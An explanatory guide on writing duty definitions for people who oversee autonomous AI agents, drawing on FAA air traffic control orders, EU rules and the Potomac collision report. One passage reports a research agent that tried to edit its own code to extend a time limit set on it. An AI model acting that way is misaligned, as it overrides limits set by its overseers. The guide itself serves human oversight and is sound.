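# Writing duty definitions for people who oversee autonomous AI agents

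## What a duty definition for an overseer contains

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running commands or changing records, to reach a goal that someone gave it. Organisations that use agents commonly assign overseers, who watch the agents, approve some of their actions, review their work and stop them when they go wrong. A duty definition is a written statement of what an overseer must do, must not do and may decide alone, and of how much work the role may carry. Few overseers of AI seem to have one. People often propose human oversight as a safeguard, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) remarks that what it should entail is "typically unspecified".

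Overseers often get some version of the instruction "monitor the agent and intervene when necessary". A published example is Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page for an agent that works through websites in the user's browser. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and asks users to be extra watchful when the agent does "anything where a mistake could be a problem". Users can press Stop if they see something they don't like, and Google holds them responsible for the agent's mistakes.

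Suppose a shop gives an employee the same instruction for an agent that reads order histories, answers customers' complaints, edits account records and issues refunds. The employee cannot tell from the instruction whether to look at all of these actions or only the refunds.

It is also unclear what counts as having checked an agent's work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a biology laboratory that gave an agent data on the movement of fruit flies. The agent was supposed to average the speed of each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the answer fell within the accepted tolerance. Anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. The researchers found the fault when they went back through the trace, the record of the agent's steps. Both ways of checking fit the word "monitor", but reading the trace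 can take far longer. In another of the paper's examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one simple geography question, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

"When necessary" is no better as a threshold. A refund of twice the usual size may be an error or a fair settlement, and the employee has to decide which while the agent keeps working. The employee also doesn't know whether they may answer the phone while watching the agent, or how many tasks are too many to watch without help. Google lets subscribers to its AI Ultra plan request up to 200 multi-step tasks a day, which is one every 2.4 minutes over eight hours, but it publishes no limit for the person watching the agent.

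European law requires more than this but still leaves most of the detail to the employer. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and halt it. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. Neither article sets a number of cases per hour, a maximum length of watch or a point at which an overseer should halt a single piece of work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) has postponed the high-risk duties, including those in both articles.

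### The points at which a person can act

An agent works in a loop, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes its parts. A language model reads the goal and its standing instructions, plans a series of steps and calls a tool to carry out the first, such as querying a database. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step or revises the plan. Passi and Singh stress that whoever sets the goal delegates discretion as well as labour, because the model decides how to pursue it. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions.

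A person can first act before the agent starts, by limiting which files and accounts it may touch and how much money it may use. Once set, a limit needs no further attention from the overseer, but it covers only failures that someone foresaw, and the agent must not be able to change it. Passi and Singh report that when the company Sakana AI tested a research agent under a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiment, as it should have. IMDA accordingly prefers blocking a tool at the system level to instructing the agent not to use it.

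A person can also read and correct the agent's plan. One reading then covers many actions, provided the agent follows the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and several assumed that the agent would follow it.

Approving actions one at a time is more exact and more tiring. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. IMDA suggests prompts for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and gives as an example the defaults of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy reads files without asking. It asks before it edits them, and the approval lasts for that session. It also asks before it runs a shell command, but this approval is permanent for the project or command unless the monitoring software flags something suspicious.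 How long an approval lasts therefore matters as well as what it covers, because one click on the first day may cover commands that nobody looks at for months.

A person who watches an agent live can catch a problem that nobody foresaw while there is still time to stop it. Watching live also demands the most attention, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over tasks small enough to check afterwards.

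The last point is post hoc review, in which the reviewer checks the work after the agent has acted. The reviewer can take time and check only a sample, but cannot prevent the action, so this review is acceptable for an edit to a draft but too late for a payment.

A duty definition has to assign each kind of action to one or more of these points. The shop might put a hard cap on every refund, require approval above some lower sum, and have the employee review a sample of the agent's letters each afternoon. That may be sensible, but nobody would be watching the agent live, so the word "monitor" should come out of the employee's instructions.

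### The parts of the definition

A duty definition has nine parts, which cover what the one-line instruction leaves open. The example clauses below are for the refund agent. "Escalation" in the fourth row means passing a case to someone more senior for a decision.

| Part | What it settles | Example clause |
|---|---|---|
| Primary duty | Which task comes first when the overseer cannot do everything | Refund approvals come before all other work |
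| Required acts | What the overseer must do, and on which items, to have checked | Open the order record and compare it with the refund before approving |
| Prohibited acts | What the overseer must not do during a watch or review | Take no customer calls while on approval duty |
| Discretion | What the overseer may decide alone and what needs escalation | Approve up to a set sum; send anything larger to a manager |
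| Stop authority | Who may halt the agent without asking, and on what signs | Halt the agent if it pays the same claim twice |
| Workload limit | How many items, agents and hours one person may carry | At most N requests an hour; the agent waits when the queue is full |
| Relief and handover | Who takes over, and what the agent may do in the gap | No payments until the next overseer has read the open cases |
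| Competence | What the overseer must know and keep practising | Has handled refunds by hand and still does so every month |
| Measurement | How the organisation learns whether the duty works | Plant false claims in the queue and record how many the overseer catches |

Gaube and colleagues offer a template with entries for several of these parts, including the overseer's task, competence, authority to halt the system, decision thresholds and escalation procedures. Filling it in can expose gaps. In a hiring case, it showed that two people held formal oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The template has no separate entry for a workload cap or for tasks the overseer must refuse. These clauses probably cost an employer the most, which is a reason to write them down.

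Some prohibitions concern incentives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user often has to pursue their own goal while policing the agent. It proposes separating these roles, so that the person who approves an output does not gain from the approval, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The second proposal binds the overseer's manager more than the overseer, and a duty definition can specify this.

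A clause that gives someone authority to stop an agent has to name the control that ends the work as well as the person who may use it. For example, Google's help page also covers Gemini Spark, an assistant that can use the same browser agent. If the user presses Stop in the browser's side panel, Gemini may continue the task in a remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the task, the user must press a different Stop button, in Spark's own text box. Passi and Singh list other powers to allocate, such as revoking the agent's credentials, requiring a rerun and contesting an output before anyone relies on it. They add that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell when to pause. An overseer who isn't required to open the trace will often lack the information to decide when to pause.

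For workload and relief, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running or high-stakes work. They argue that such measures keep working when the overseer is tired because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment. IMDA says the system should refuse the action by default when no supervisor can be reached. On competence, Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, since people who stop practising a skill become worse at judging it in others' work. All of this is reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on research into other kinds of automation, and their position paper reports no trial of the package on people who oversee agents.

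### Detection rate, false alarm and base rate

Measuring an overseer's performance requires a few terms from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to overseers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a reviewer catches. A false alarm is a harmless item that the reviewer stops or escalates, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items treated this way. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful.

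Take 1,000 actions by an agent, 5 of them harmful. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones. In whole numbers:

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless | 20 | 975 | 995 |
| Total | 23 | 977 | 1,000 |

The reviewer made the right decision on 978 actions, or 97.8%. A colleague who approves everything without looking is right on 995, or 99.5%. An organisation that scores its overseers by the share of correct decisions will therefore prefer the colleague. The careful reviewer prevents 3 harms but makes 20 needless stops. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, that is worthwhile if a harmful action does more damage than about seven needless stops.

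The people involved may dislike this tradeoff. Of the 23 stops, 20 held up harmless work, about seven in every eight, and colleagues who wait on the agent will notice. This is due more to the low rate of harmful actions than to any lack of skill. If 50 of the thousand actions were harmful, the same reviewer would catch 30 and stop 19 harmless ones, so most stops would be justified.

IMDA recommends that organisations track how often overseers reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. In this example, the careful reviewer rejects 2.3% of actions, a perfect one would reject 0.5%, and the one who never looks rejects none. Rates of 0.5% and zero are hard to tell apart over a week's work, so a low rate on its own doesn't show whether a reviewer is perfect or never looks.

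The detection rate is the figure that matters, but ordinary work seldom reveals it because a harm that the reviewer missed may never come to light. Even if it did, five cases would be too few, since a reviewer who catches only 30% of problems would still catch three or more out of five about one time in six. Organisations therefore use seeded checks, which are harmless test items with known answers, planted in the normal flow of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that such checks are workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data for appraisals, and that people learn to adjust their work to score well. The measurement clause should state who sees the results and what they may do with them.

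### What each kind of evidence can show

Written rules show what an organisation demands, but not whether those demands work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, make this point about checklists. An auditor can confirm that there is a stop button, a training course or a maximum duration for oversight tasks without learning whether the overseer catches any problems. Their alternative is to test overseers on the job they actually do, but this costs far more and the results may not carry over to other settings.

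Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how a person's attention diverged from their duties on one occasion. But investigators pick cases because they ended badly, and nobody counts how often the same conduct did no harm. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause. They are the main source of evidence for three effects: detection falls as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement), people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare (the prevalence effect), and they check less when a system has usually been right (automation complacency). However, the experiments use artificial tasks and volunteers with little at stake.

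Code review and content moderation provide many records of real work, but these usually don't list what reviewers missed, and harder items may go to better reviewers, which makes comparisons less reliable. Controlled tests of people checking AI agents come closest to the overseer's job and can include planted errors, but each test covers particular agents and a particular interface, and both change fast. Interviews explain why people work as they do, but they don't provide detection rates, and their samples can be narrow. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Models of reviewer capacity use assumed arrival rates and checking times to estimate how many agents one person can oversee, and the estimate is only as accurate as the checking times used.

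## What air traffic control orders and other rules require and forbid

Regulators define the duties of air traffic control staff on watch in more detail than those of almost any other job. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has two main orders: JO 7210.3, which covers how managers and supervisors run a facility, and JO 7110.65, which covers how controllers handle aircraft. JO 7210.3EE, the current edition of the first order, took effect in February 2025. The publication schedule in FAA's *Section 1. Introduction* lists three later sets of changes, the last on 9 July 2026, and a successor, JO 7210.3FF, on 24 December 2026.

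Controllers give instructions to pilots throughout a shift, so their job is more active than watching an AI agent. An overseer's job is closer to that of the person in charge of the watch, who supervises other people's work, corrects mistakes and assigns staff to positions. Chapter 2 of the order sets out that person's duties, in Section 6 for control towers and radar facilities and in Section 5 for flight service stations, which give pilots information but do not keep aircraft apart.

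### Verbs with fixed meanings

In FAA orders, "must" means a procedure is mandatory, "must not" that it is prohibited, "should" that it is recommended and "may" that it is optional. JO 7210.3EE defines these terms in paragraph 1-2-3. FAA's *Section 2. Authority and Order Use*, from another order, and PointSixtyFive's *Section 2. Terms of Reference*, which contains the definitions from JO 7110.65, give the same four meanings. "Will" refers only to the future and never creates a requirement.

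The choice of verb has practical effects. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2011), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined two sentences of JO 7210.3. Under the first, a supervisor who also handles traffic "should" do so only on a limited basis, such as in quiet periods. The NTSB pointed out that "should" left this to the discretion of whoever arranged the staffing. Under the second, another qualified person "must" take over the watch if the supervisor is doing something that interferes with supervision. Although this is mandatory, somebody has to decide what counts as interference, and the NTSB thought this sentence was also open to interpretation.

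A duty definition can leave too much to the overseer's discretion in two ways. "The overseer should open the order record before approving a refund" allows the overseer to skip the record. "The overseer must open the order record when a refund looks unusual" lets the overseer decide what looks unusual. A clause avoids both problems if it uses "must" and a condition that anyone can check, such as a refund above a set amount.

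### The person in charge of the watch

A manager, a supervisor or a controller-in-charge (a controller put in charge of the shift) may supervise a watch. FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* lists eleven minimum tasks for this person, including correcting mistakes on the spot, managing the volume of traffic, assigning positions and breaks, reducing distractions in the room, and office work such as processing leave requests and collecting data. The list also includes listening in on radio frequencies and telephone lines, but only "workload permitting", so a busy supervisor may drop the task that most resembles monitoring.

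The order counts a person as available only when they are physically present in the operational area and able to perform the main duties of the role. If a supervisor leaves the area or starts something that interferes with supervising, another qualified person must take over. By this test, an overseer who is in a meeting with the agent's dashboard open does not count as available.

Air traffic control rules also limit how much one person may supervise. In centres that control aircraft en route, an operations supervisor may oversee one area of specialisation, which is a group of airspace sectors. A regional director may approve a second area, subject to yearly renewal. The supervisor may oversee both at once only with a direct line of sight to each, and only in overnight configurations or at times specified in the approval. Because the limit is set by area rather than by number of aircraft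 or controllers, the supervisor's workload can still vary a lot.

A controller-in-charge at an FAA facility must have been certified there for six months and be current in the work. Since the July 2026 changes, a regional director may waive the six-month requirement for a facility that needs people sooner. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* sets the length of these waivers at two years.

Supervisors may also work traffic themselves, and the NTSB asked the FAA in 2011 to forbid this. Its letter describes several incidents, including one at Reading, Pennsylvania, in August 2008, when a controller was handling the runway while in charge of the shift. The controller cleared one aircraft for a low approach to a closed runway without an altitude restriction, and ten minutes later cleared another to land on it. A colleague qualified to take charge was on a break. The NTSB found that in all but one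 of the incidents, the facility had enough qualified people on duty for a separate supervisor. The incidents support the view that people supervise themselves badly, but the board looked only at shifts on which something had gone wrong. Its letter includes no estimate of how often shifts pass without error when the supervisor also works traffic.

The FAA still allows the combination. In August 2025 it moved partway towards the NTSB's position with *Watch Supervision Assignments*, which states that supervision as a separate job is critical to safety. Facilities must have procedures to staff it "to the maximum extent possible" and must report every period without it to a district manager. The FAA put this into the order itself in January 2026 because its executives considered the position important, and it cited no study. The reporting requirement may have more effect than the staffing one,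 since it leaves a record of each gap. An organisation that runs agents could easily copy it by logging every hour in which the overseer was also doing another job.

### The rule on administrative tasks

On 27 August 2006 an airliner tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The only controller in the tower had cleared it for takeoff and then turned to the traffic count, an administrative tally of flights, instead of watching it leave. The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the pilots. According to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007), the board's members decided only by a narrow vote that the controller's actions were not a cause.

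FAA rules did not specifically require controllers to watch a takeoff, so each controller decided whether to do so. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) asked the FAA to revise JO 7110.65 to indicate that controllers "should refrain from performing administrative tasks" while aircraft are moving in their area of responsibility. The board reasoned that watching takeoffs and landings can reveal unexpected dangers, whereas the traffic count could have waited.

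The letter cites research in which tower controllers spent about 38% of their time looking out of the window, and it says they cannot watch everything. That research describes how controllers divide their attention, but it doesn't measure how many more pilot errors they would catch if they put off their paperwork. The Lexington controller acknowledged that he might have noticed that the plane was on the wrong runway if he had been looking out. The recommendation therefore rested on one accident and a plausible argument, not on a test of the proposed rule.

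The FAA convened a working group in September 2008 and accepted the recommendation. FAA's *Watch Supervision* (2010), a notice effective 1 May 2010, added one sentence to JO 7210.3: "Administrative duties must not be accomplished to the detriment of any operational duty." The sentence became permanent in March 2011, as FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) records, and it is still in the order.

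The FAA described this change as incorporating the NTSB's recommendation, but the two rules differ considerably. The NTSB had named JO 7110.65, the order for controllers, but the FAA changed the paragraph on watch supervision in JO 7210.3. The FAA's rule applies only when the administrative work harms an operational duty, whereas the NTSB's would have applied whenever aircraft were moving. However, the FAA wrote "must not", which is stronger than the NTSB's "should refrain".

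The sentence names no one, so whom it applies to depends on where it appears in the order. It applies to managers, supervisors and controllers-in-charge while they supervise a watch at a tower, radar or en route facility, and to a controller working alone there, whose duties then include supervising the watch. It does not directly apply to a controller who works a position under a separate supervisor. FAA's *Section 5. Watch Coverage-Flight Service Stations* has no such sentence, but it requires managers to avoid, as far as practicable, scheduling supervisors for other duties when they know traffic will be heavy.

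The present rule would have applied to the Lexington controller because he was alone, but it isn't clear that he would have broken it. He would have needed to recognise that the count was harming an operational duty, and at the time watching the takeoff was left to his judgement. The NTSB's wording would have ruled out the count simply because the airliner was moving.

The NTSB's version is the better model for overseers of agents, because an overseer can see whether an agent is running but cannot easily judge whether answering an email is making them miss something. Its drawback is that an overseer whose agent runs all day has no time for other work, so the employer has to schedule that time separately.

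### Priorities, combined positions and lone controllers

The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of JO 7110.65, requires controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and to use good judgement in ordering everything else. They must also provide additional services to pilots when the work allows. The FAA lists what may prevent this, including traffic volume, congested frequencies, workload and a controller's physical inability to scan for the situations involved. A controller who drops these services under pressure is following the order, so nobody has to decide at the busiest moment whether dropping them is permitted. A duty definition for someone who oversees AI agents could likewise name the reviews to drop first.

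A controller who sees an aircraft dangerously close to terrain or other traffic must tell the colleague responsible for that aircraft, and must not assume that the colleague has already noticed. The same duty would help in the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues describe, where two people shared the oversight.

Controllers must make sure that the supervisor knows about a potential overload, and the supervisor can then bring in more people. Neither the duty priority rule nor Section 6 caps the number of aircraft one controller may handle. Limiting the workload therefore depends on somebody noticing the overload and reporting it, which is harder for an overseer who works alone.

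The FAA is stricter about combining positions. A facility may combine them based on traffic and people's qualifications, but it must not add other functions to the local control position, which handles the runways, unless traffic is significantly reduced. Even when the airport is quiet, the FAA forbids combining local control with any non-local position during "line up and wait" operations, in which an aircraft waits on the runway for takeoff clearance. This ties the strictest rule to a particular hazard, so a supervisor can tell from the operation alone that the positions must be separate.

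A flat ban still depends on people following it. At Washington Dulles in September 2007, a controller working every position in the tower told a Learjet to taxi onto a closed runway and hold, despite an earlier version of this ban. The jet missed a survey crew's vehicle by about 600 feet. Two controllers were on the shift, but they were taking turns on two-hour breaks, against local policy. Investigators looked at combined positions again after the Washington collision of January 2025.

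At combined tower and radar facilities, managers must assign at least two certified people to a midnight shift unless they have nobody available. When one controller runs an area alone between midnight and 5 a.m., neighbouring controllers who hand over an aircraft must telephone or get a positive acknowledgement, such as a keystroke. If nobody answers, they must immediately try to find out what has happened to the lone controller. Facilities can suspend this procedure when traffic picks up. The FAA also requires a lone controller who leaves the room to tell the neighbouring facilities on leaving and on returning.

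An agent could run a similar check by asking the overseer to respond before each consequential batch of work and pausing if no reply comes. A reply shows that somebody is at the desk, but not how carefully they are reading.

### Hours, breaks and sleep

Two sets of rules limit tower controllers' working hours. One is a federal regulation, which the FAA applies to certificated tower operators. It has an exception for emergencies. The other, Section 6 of JO 7210.3EE, is mostly stricter. The 2016 text of the regulation appears below.

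| Limit | Federal regulation | Order JO 7210.3EE |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 consecutive hours, or 10 in 24 without sufficient rest | 10 operational hours in a shift; anything beyond must be other work |
| Rest between shifts | 8 hours, for those who exceed 10 hours in 24 | 10 hours before any shift; 12 before and after a midnight shift |
| Weekly rest | 24 consecutive hours in 7 days | 30 consecutive hours in 7 days |

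Hours worked before a shift count towards the ten-hour limit. Controllers may not work more than six shifts without a regular day off. Flight service station staff have similar limits of ten hours a day and six days in a row.

None of these rules limits how long a controller may work a position without a break. Supervisors must share breaks fairly and see that they are "of a reasonable duration", and for flight service stations the FAA says it sets no specific length. The order caps the shift but leaves the length of each watch to local management and union agreements. For an overseer, the length of the watch may matter more than the length of the shift, if attention falls within the first hour. The FAA wrote in *Relief Periods* (2012) that breaks "rejuvenate cognitive performance", which is plausible but doesn't give a scheduler a number to use.

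Scientific evidence did influence the rest required between shifts. In April 2007 the NTSB asked the FAA for rest periods long enough for restorative sleep. Seventeen years later, in a memo to staff, the FAA linked new rest periods to a report by a panel of scientists (FAA, 2024). The panel had also found violations of the existing limits. In July 2024 the FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), signed an agreement on fatigue that included 12 hours off before a midnight shift.

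FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift for all of 2026, so the general minimum of 10 hours applies instead. The requirement for 12 hours off afterwards remains. Daniels (2025), in *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update*, a notice to union members, reports that the FAA and NATCA agreed on the suspension, citing current staffing levels and concerns about meeting the required time between shifts. The suspension lapses on 31 December 2026.

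Employers of overseers will face the same pressure, since the agents can keep working when nobody is free to watch them. A duty definition that limits hours should also state which agents stop when the organisation is short of staff. Otherwise, employers will probably abandon the limit before anything else.

Under FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), which took effect on 6 August 2026, the person supervising the watch must not condone or permit sleep in operational areas where controllers control and separate aircraft. The ban applies only in those areas, so it no longer covers naps in a break room. Previously, supervisors had to prevent people from sleeping during any period when they had assigned duties, and an older version forbade sleep anywhere on duty.

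The change follows from the July 2024 agreement, in which FAA and NATCA (2024) provided for lifting bans on sleeping outside the operational area during breaks. They also planned a minimum length for recuperative breaks, naps where staffing and workload allow, and education on being fully alert before returning. The August notice changes only where people may sleep. It sets no minimum length for a break or for the time between waking and taking a position again. It expires on 24 December 2026, the day the new edition of the order takes effect.

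### Handing over a position

Controllers must follow a standard procedure whenever one takes over a position from another. The FAA's *Appendix D. Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) gives as a reason that people differed in what they covered in briefings and how they covered it. In its order for flight services, the FAA adds that major problems occur when people rely on memory without routines or reminders, and that the handover itself adds work at a busy moment.

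The procedure deals with the extra work by having the incoming controller read the written status information first, so the two controllers can focus their conversation on what has changed in the last few minutes. The outgoing controller gives the briefing, and the incoming one asks questions until they fully understand the situation. Responsibility passes only after that, and the outgoing controller stays long enough to see whether the colleague needs help. A recent amendment, described in FAA's *Explanation of Changes* for JO 7110.65, has controllers keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing. Under an older edition of JO 7210.3, facilities also had to record briefings as far as practicable.

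An overseer taking over an agent could use almost the same sequence. They would read the open cases, the pending approvals and any changed limits, then ask the outgoing overseer about anything odd in the past hour. The outgoing overseer would keep stop authority until the incoming one accepted it. The FAA's reasons for the briefing come from experience, and it gives no figures for errors before and after it standardised the briefing. Still, the procedure takes a few minutes and would be easy to try.

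### Rules for people who supervise automated systems

Controllers supervise people and aircraft. Several newer rules cover people who supervise software, and they are much less detailed about the working day.

The EU AI Act's two main oversight articles bind providers and deployers rather than the overseer directly. The postponed high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A deployer that suspends a system because of a risk must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. That deadline applies to the organisation, and the Act sets no time limit for an overseer to react to a bad output.

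Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the risk of relying too much on the system, but it cites no experiment in which this awareness made people check better.

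EU rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 applies to investment firms whose software places orders on financial markets. A firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to that trader must do this monitoring. This resembles the separation of roles that Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents.

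The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, while people must respond "in a timely manner". The firm must then act as soon as possible, which may mean withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Compliance staff need either access to this control or direct contact at all times with someone who has it.

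Firms must employ enough staff with the right technical knowledge, and risk and compliance staff need the authority to challenge traders. But the regulation sets no limit on how many algorithms one person may watch or on what else that person may do at the same time. Its recitals refer to a public consultation and an analysis of costs and benefits, but cite no measurements of how well people monitor trading.

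Germany's law on driverless vehicles is based on the opposite assumption, that nobody is watching all the time. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch off the autonomous driving function and release manoeuvres. When the vehicle meets something it can't handle, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It can propose a manoeuvre, such as driving around an obstacle, which the supervisor must assess and release if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre is safe.

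The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers without delay if the vehicle has put itself into the minimal-risk state. The implementing ordinance, as issued in 2022, requires a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

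This arrangement works only if the vehicle detects when it is in difficulty and can wait safely for an answer. AI agents often meet neither condition. In Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case, the agent gave no sign of its mistake. An agent that stops halfway through changing a set of customer records may leave them in a worse state than before. An organisation that wants overseers to respond only when called should first test whether the agent asks for help when it should, and what happens when it stops.

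Singapore's 2026 framework, from IMDA, is the only one of these rules written specifically for AI agents, and it is voluntary. IMDA asks organisations to choose the points at which a person must approve an action, to train the people who approve, and to check that their oversight still works. The closest the framework comes to a rule on speed is refusing an action when no supervisor can be reached, which makes the agent wait. IMDA lets each organisation decide how many requests a person handles and how long a watch lasts.

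| Rules | Who must act | How fast | Power | Competence | Limits on workload and secondary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA orders | Controllers and the person supervising the watch | Immediately for safety alerts and for a lone colleague who doesn't answer | Correct controllers, move staff between positions | Six months' certification and current practice to take charge | 10 operational hours a shift; administrative work must not harm operational duties |
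| EU AI Act | Deployers, through the overseers they assign | Without undue delay when reporting a risk | Override the output, halt the system | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | None specified |
| EU trading rules | The trader and an independent risk function | Alert within five seconds, action as soon as possible | Cancel all unexecuted orders | Technical knowledge; authority to challenge traders | "Sufficient" staff, no number |
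| German driverless vehicles | The technical supervisor | Without delay once the vehicle signals | Release a manoeuvre, deactivate the driving function | Technical qualification and driving licence | No cap on vehicles |
| Singapore framework (voluntary) | People the organisation names | No set time; the action waits | Approve or refuse actions | Training for overseers | None specified |

All five give somebody the power to intervene, but only the FAA limits a person's hours and ranks secondary work below the main duty. None states how many aircraft, algorithms, vehicles or agents one person can safely oversee, partly because the laws cover so many different systems. The EU could hardly choose one number of cases per hour for both exam scoring and credit decisions, but an employer with one agent and one kind of refund can measure how long each check takes and set an hourly number for that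 job.

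## Two fatal accidents and the duties of the people on watch

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. One controller in the airport's tower was responsible for both aircraft and ten others. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the tower's staffing almost minute by minute, so readers can compare what each person on watch was supposed to do with what they did.

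### Combined positions in the Washington tower

The tower has one position for local control, which handles aeroplanes landing and taking off, and another for helicopter control, which handles helicopters crossing the airport's airspace. One person can work both. Under the tower's written procedures, the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined" from 10 a.m. to 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but whoever was supervising could choose to combine the two. When the collision happened, on a Wednesday, one controller had been covering both positions since 3:40 p.m. The tower had staffed them separately for only about 80 minutes that day.

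Investigators never learned why the positions were combined. The supervisor on duty that evening said that someone else had made the decision, that combining the positions was "standard", and that traffic didn't warrant a change. The tower had once required supervisors to log each change and the reason for it, but it dropped these requirements in 2023 and 2024. Three certified controllers and one in training were on a break when the aircraft collided, so a staff shortage doesn't explain the decision.

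The controller took over both positions at 7:28 p.m. and was still working them at 8:48 p.m., when the collision happened. His traffic rose and fell over the last 20 minutes:

| Time before the collision | Aircraft on his frequency | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller told investigators that he started to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by board chair Homendy, adds that he considered asking for a separate helicopter controller but didn't, because a helicopter left the airspace. He would have asked if he had received two more.

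Controllers must warn the supervisor of a potential overload, but investigators found no guidance in the tower's procedures or training documents on when to ask for relief. When the controller's workload first peaked, he waited and it eased. By the second peak he was probably too busy to ask. His radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 in the last three minutes. Someone working through a queue of approval prompts could easily become too busy to ask for help as well. A workload limit for overseers should therefore depend on a count that the system keeps, and not only on the overseer asking for help.

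A rule to split the positions at ten aircraft, for example, would have applied 13 minutes before the collision, probably long enough to call somebody back from a break. Ten is easy to choose in hindsight, and the NTSB did not propose a number. But it concluded that the positions should have been separate at the time, given the volume and complexity of the traffic.

### What the controller and the assistant left undone

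About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft. The controller approved. He should also have told the airliner's crew about the helicopter, because the two aircraft were converging. He meant to do this later, but he turned first to an aeroplane waiting to take off and then to other traffic. The airliner's crew did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

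The instructor pilot had probably identified the wrong aircraft, since several were approaching in the dark as points of light. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board on the controllers' performance, Wilson (2026) explains that the repeated success of visual separation made it harder for the controller to notice when it was failing. An overseer who accepts an agent's statement that it has checked a customer's record takes a similar risk. It is safer to ask for a detail that only a real check would produce, such as the date of the last refund, than to ask whether the agent has checked.

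An automated conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and then told them to pass behind it. The crew missed the words "pass behind" because one of them had briefly pressed a microphone switch. They asked for visual separation again, and the controller approved it again.

FAA rules called for a safety alert, in which the controller gives the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, orders an immediate turn, climb or descent. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. Homendy suggests that asking the question took less mental effort than composing an alert. A stop authority clause should therefore require overseers to halt the agent before asking questions if the signs for stopping are present.

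The controller responded to the alert within about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing a call with another helicopter, so desensitisation to alerts explains little about his response. His choice of words mattered more than his speed. The alert may still have been part of the problem, because it looks and sounds the same for every conflict, however serious, and controllers at the tower said they heard it often. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances, and reasonably warns that high rates can desensitise people.

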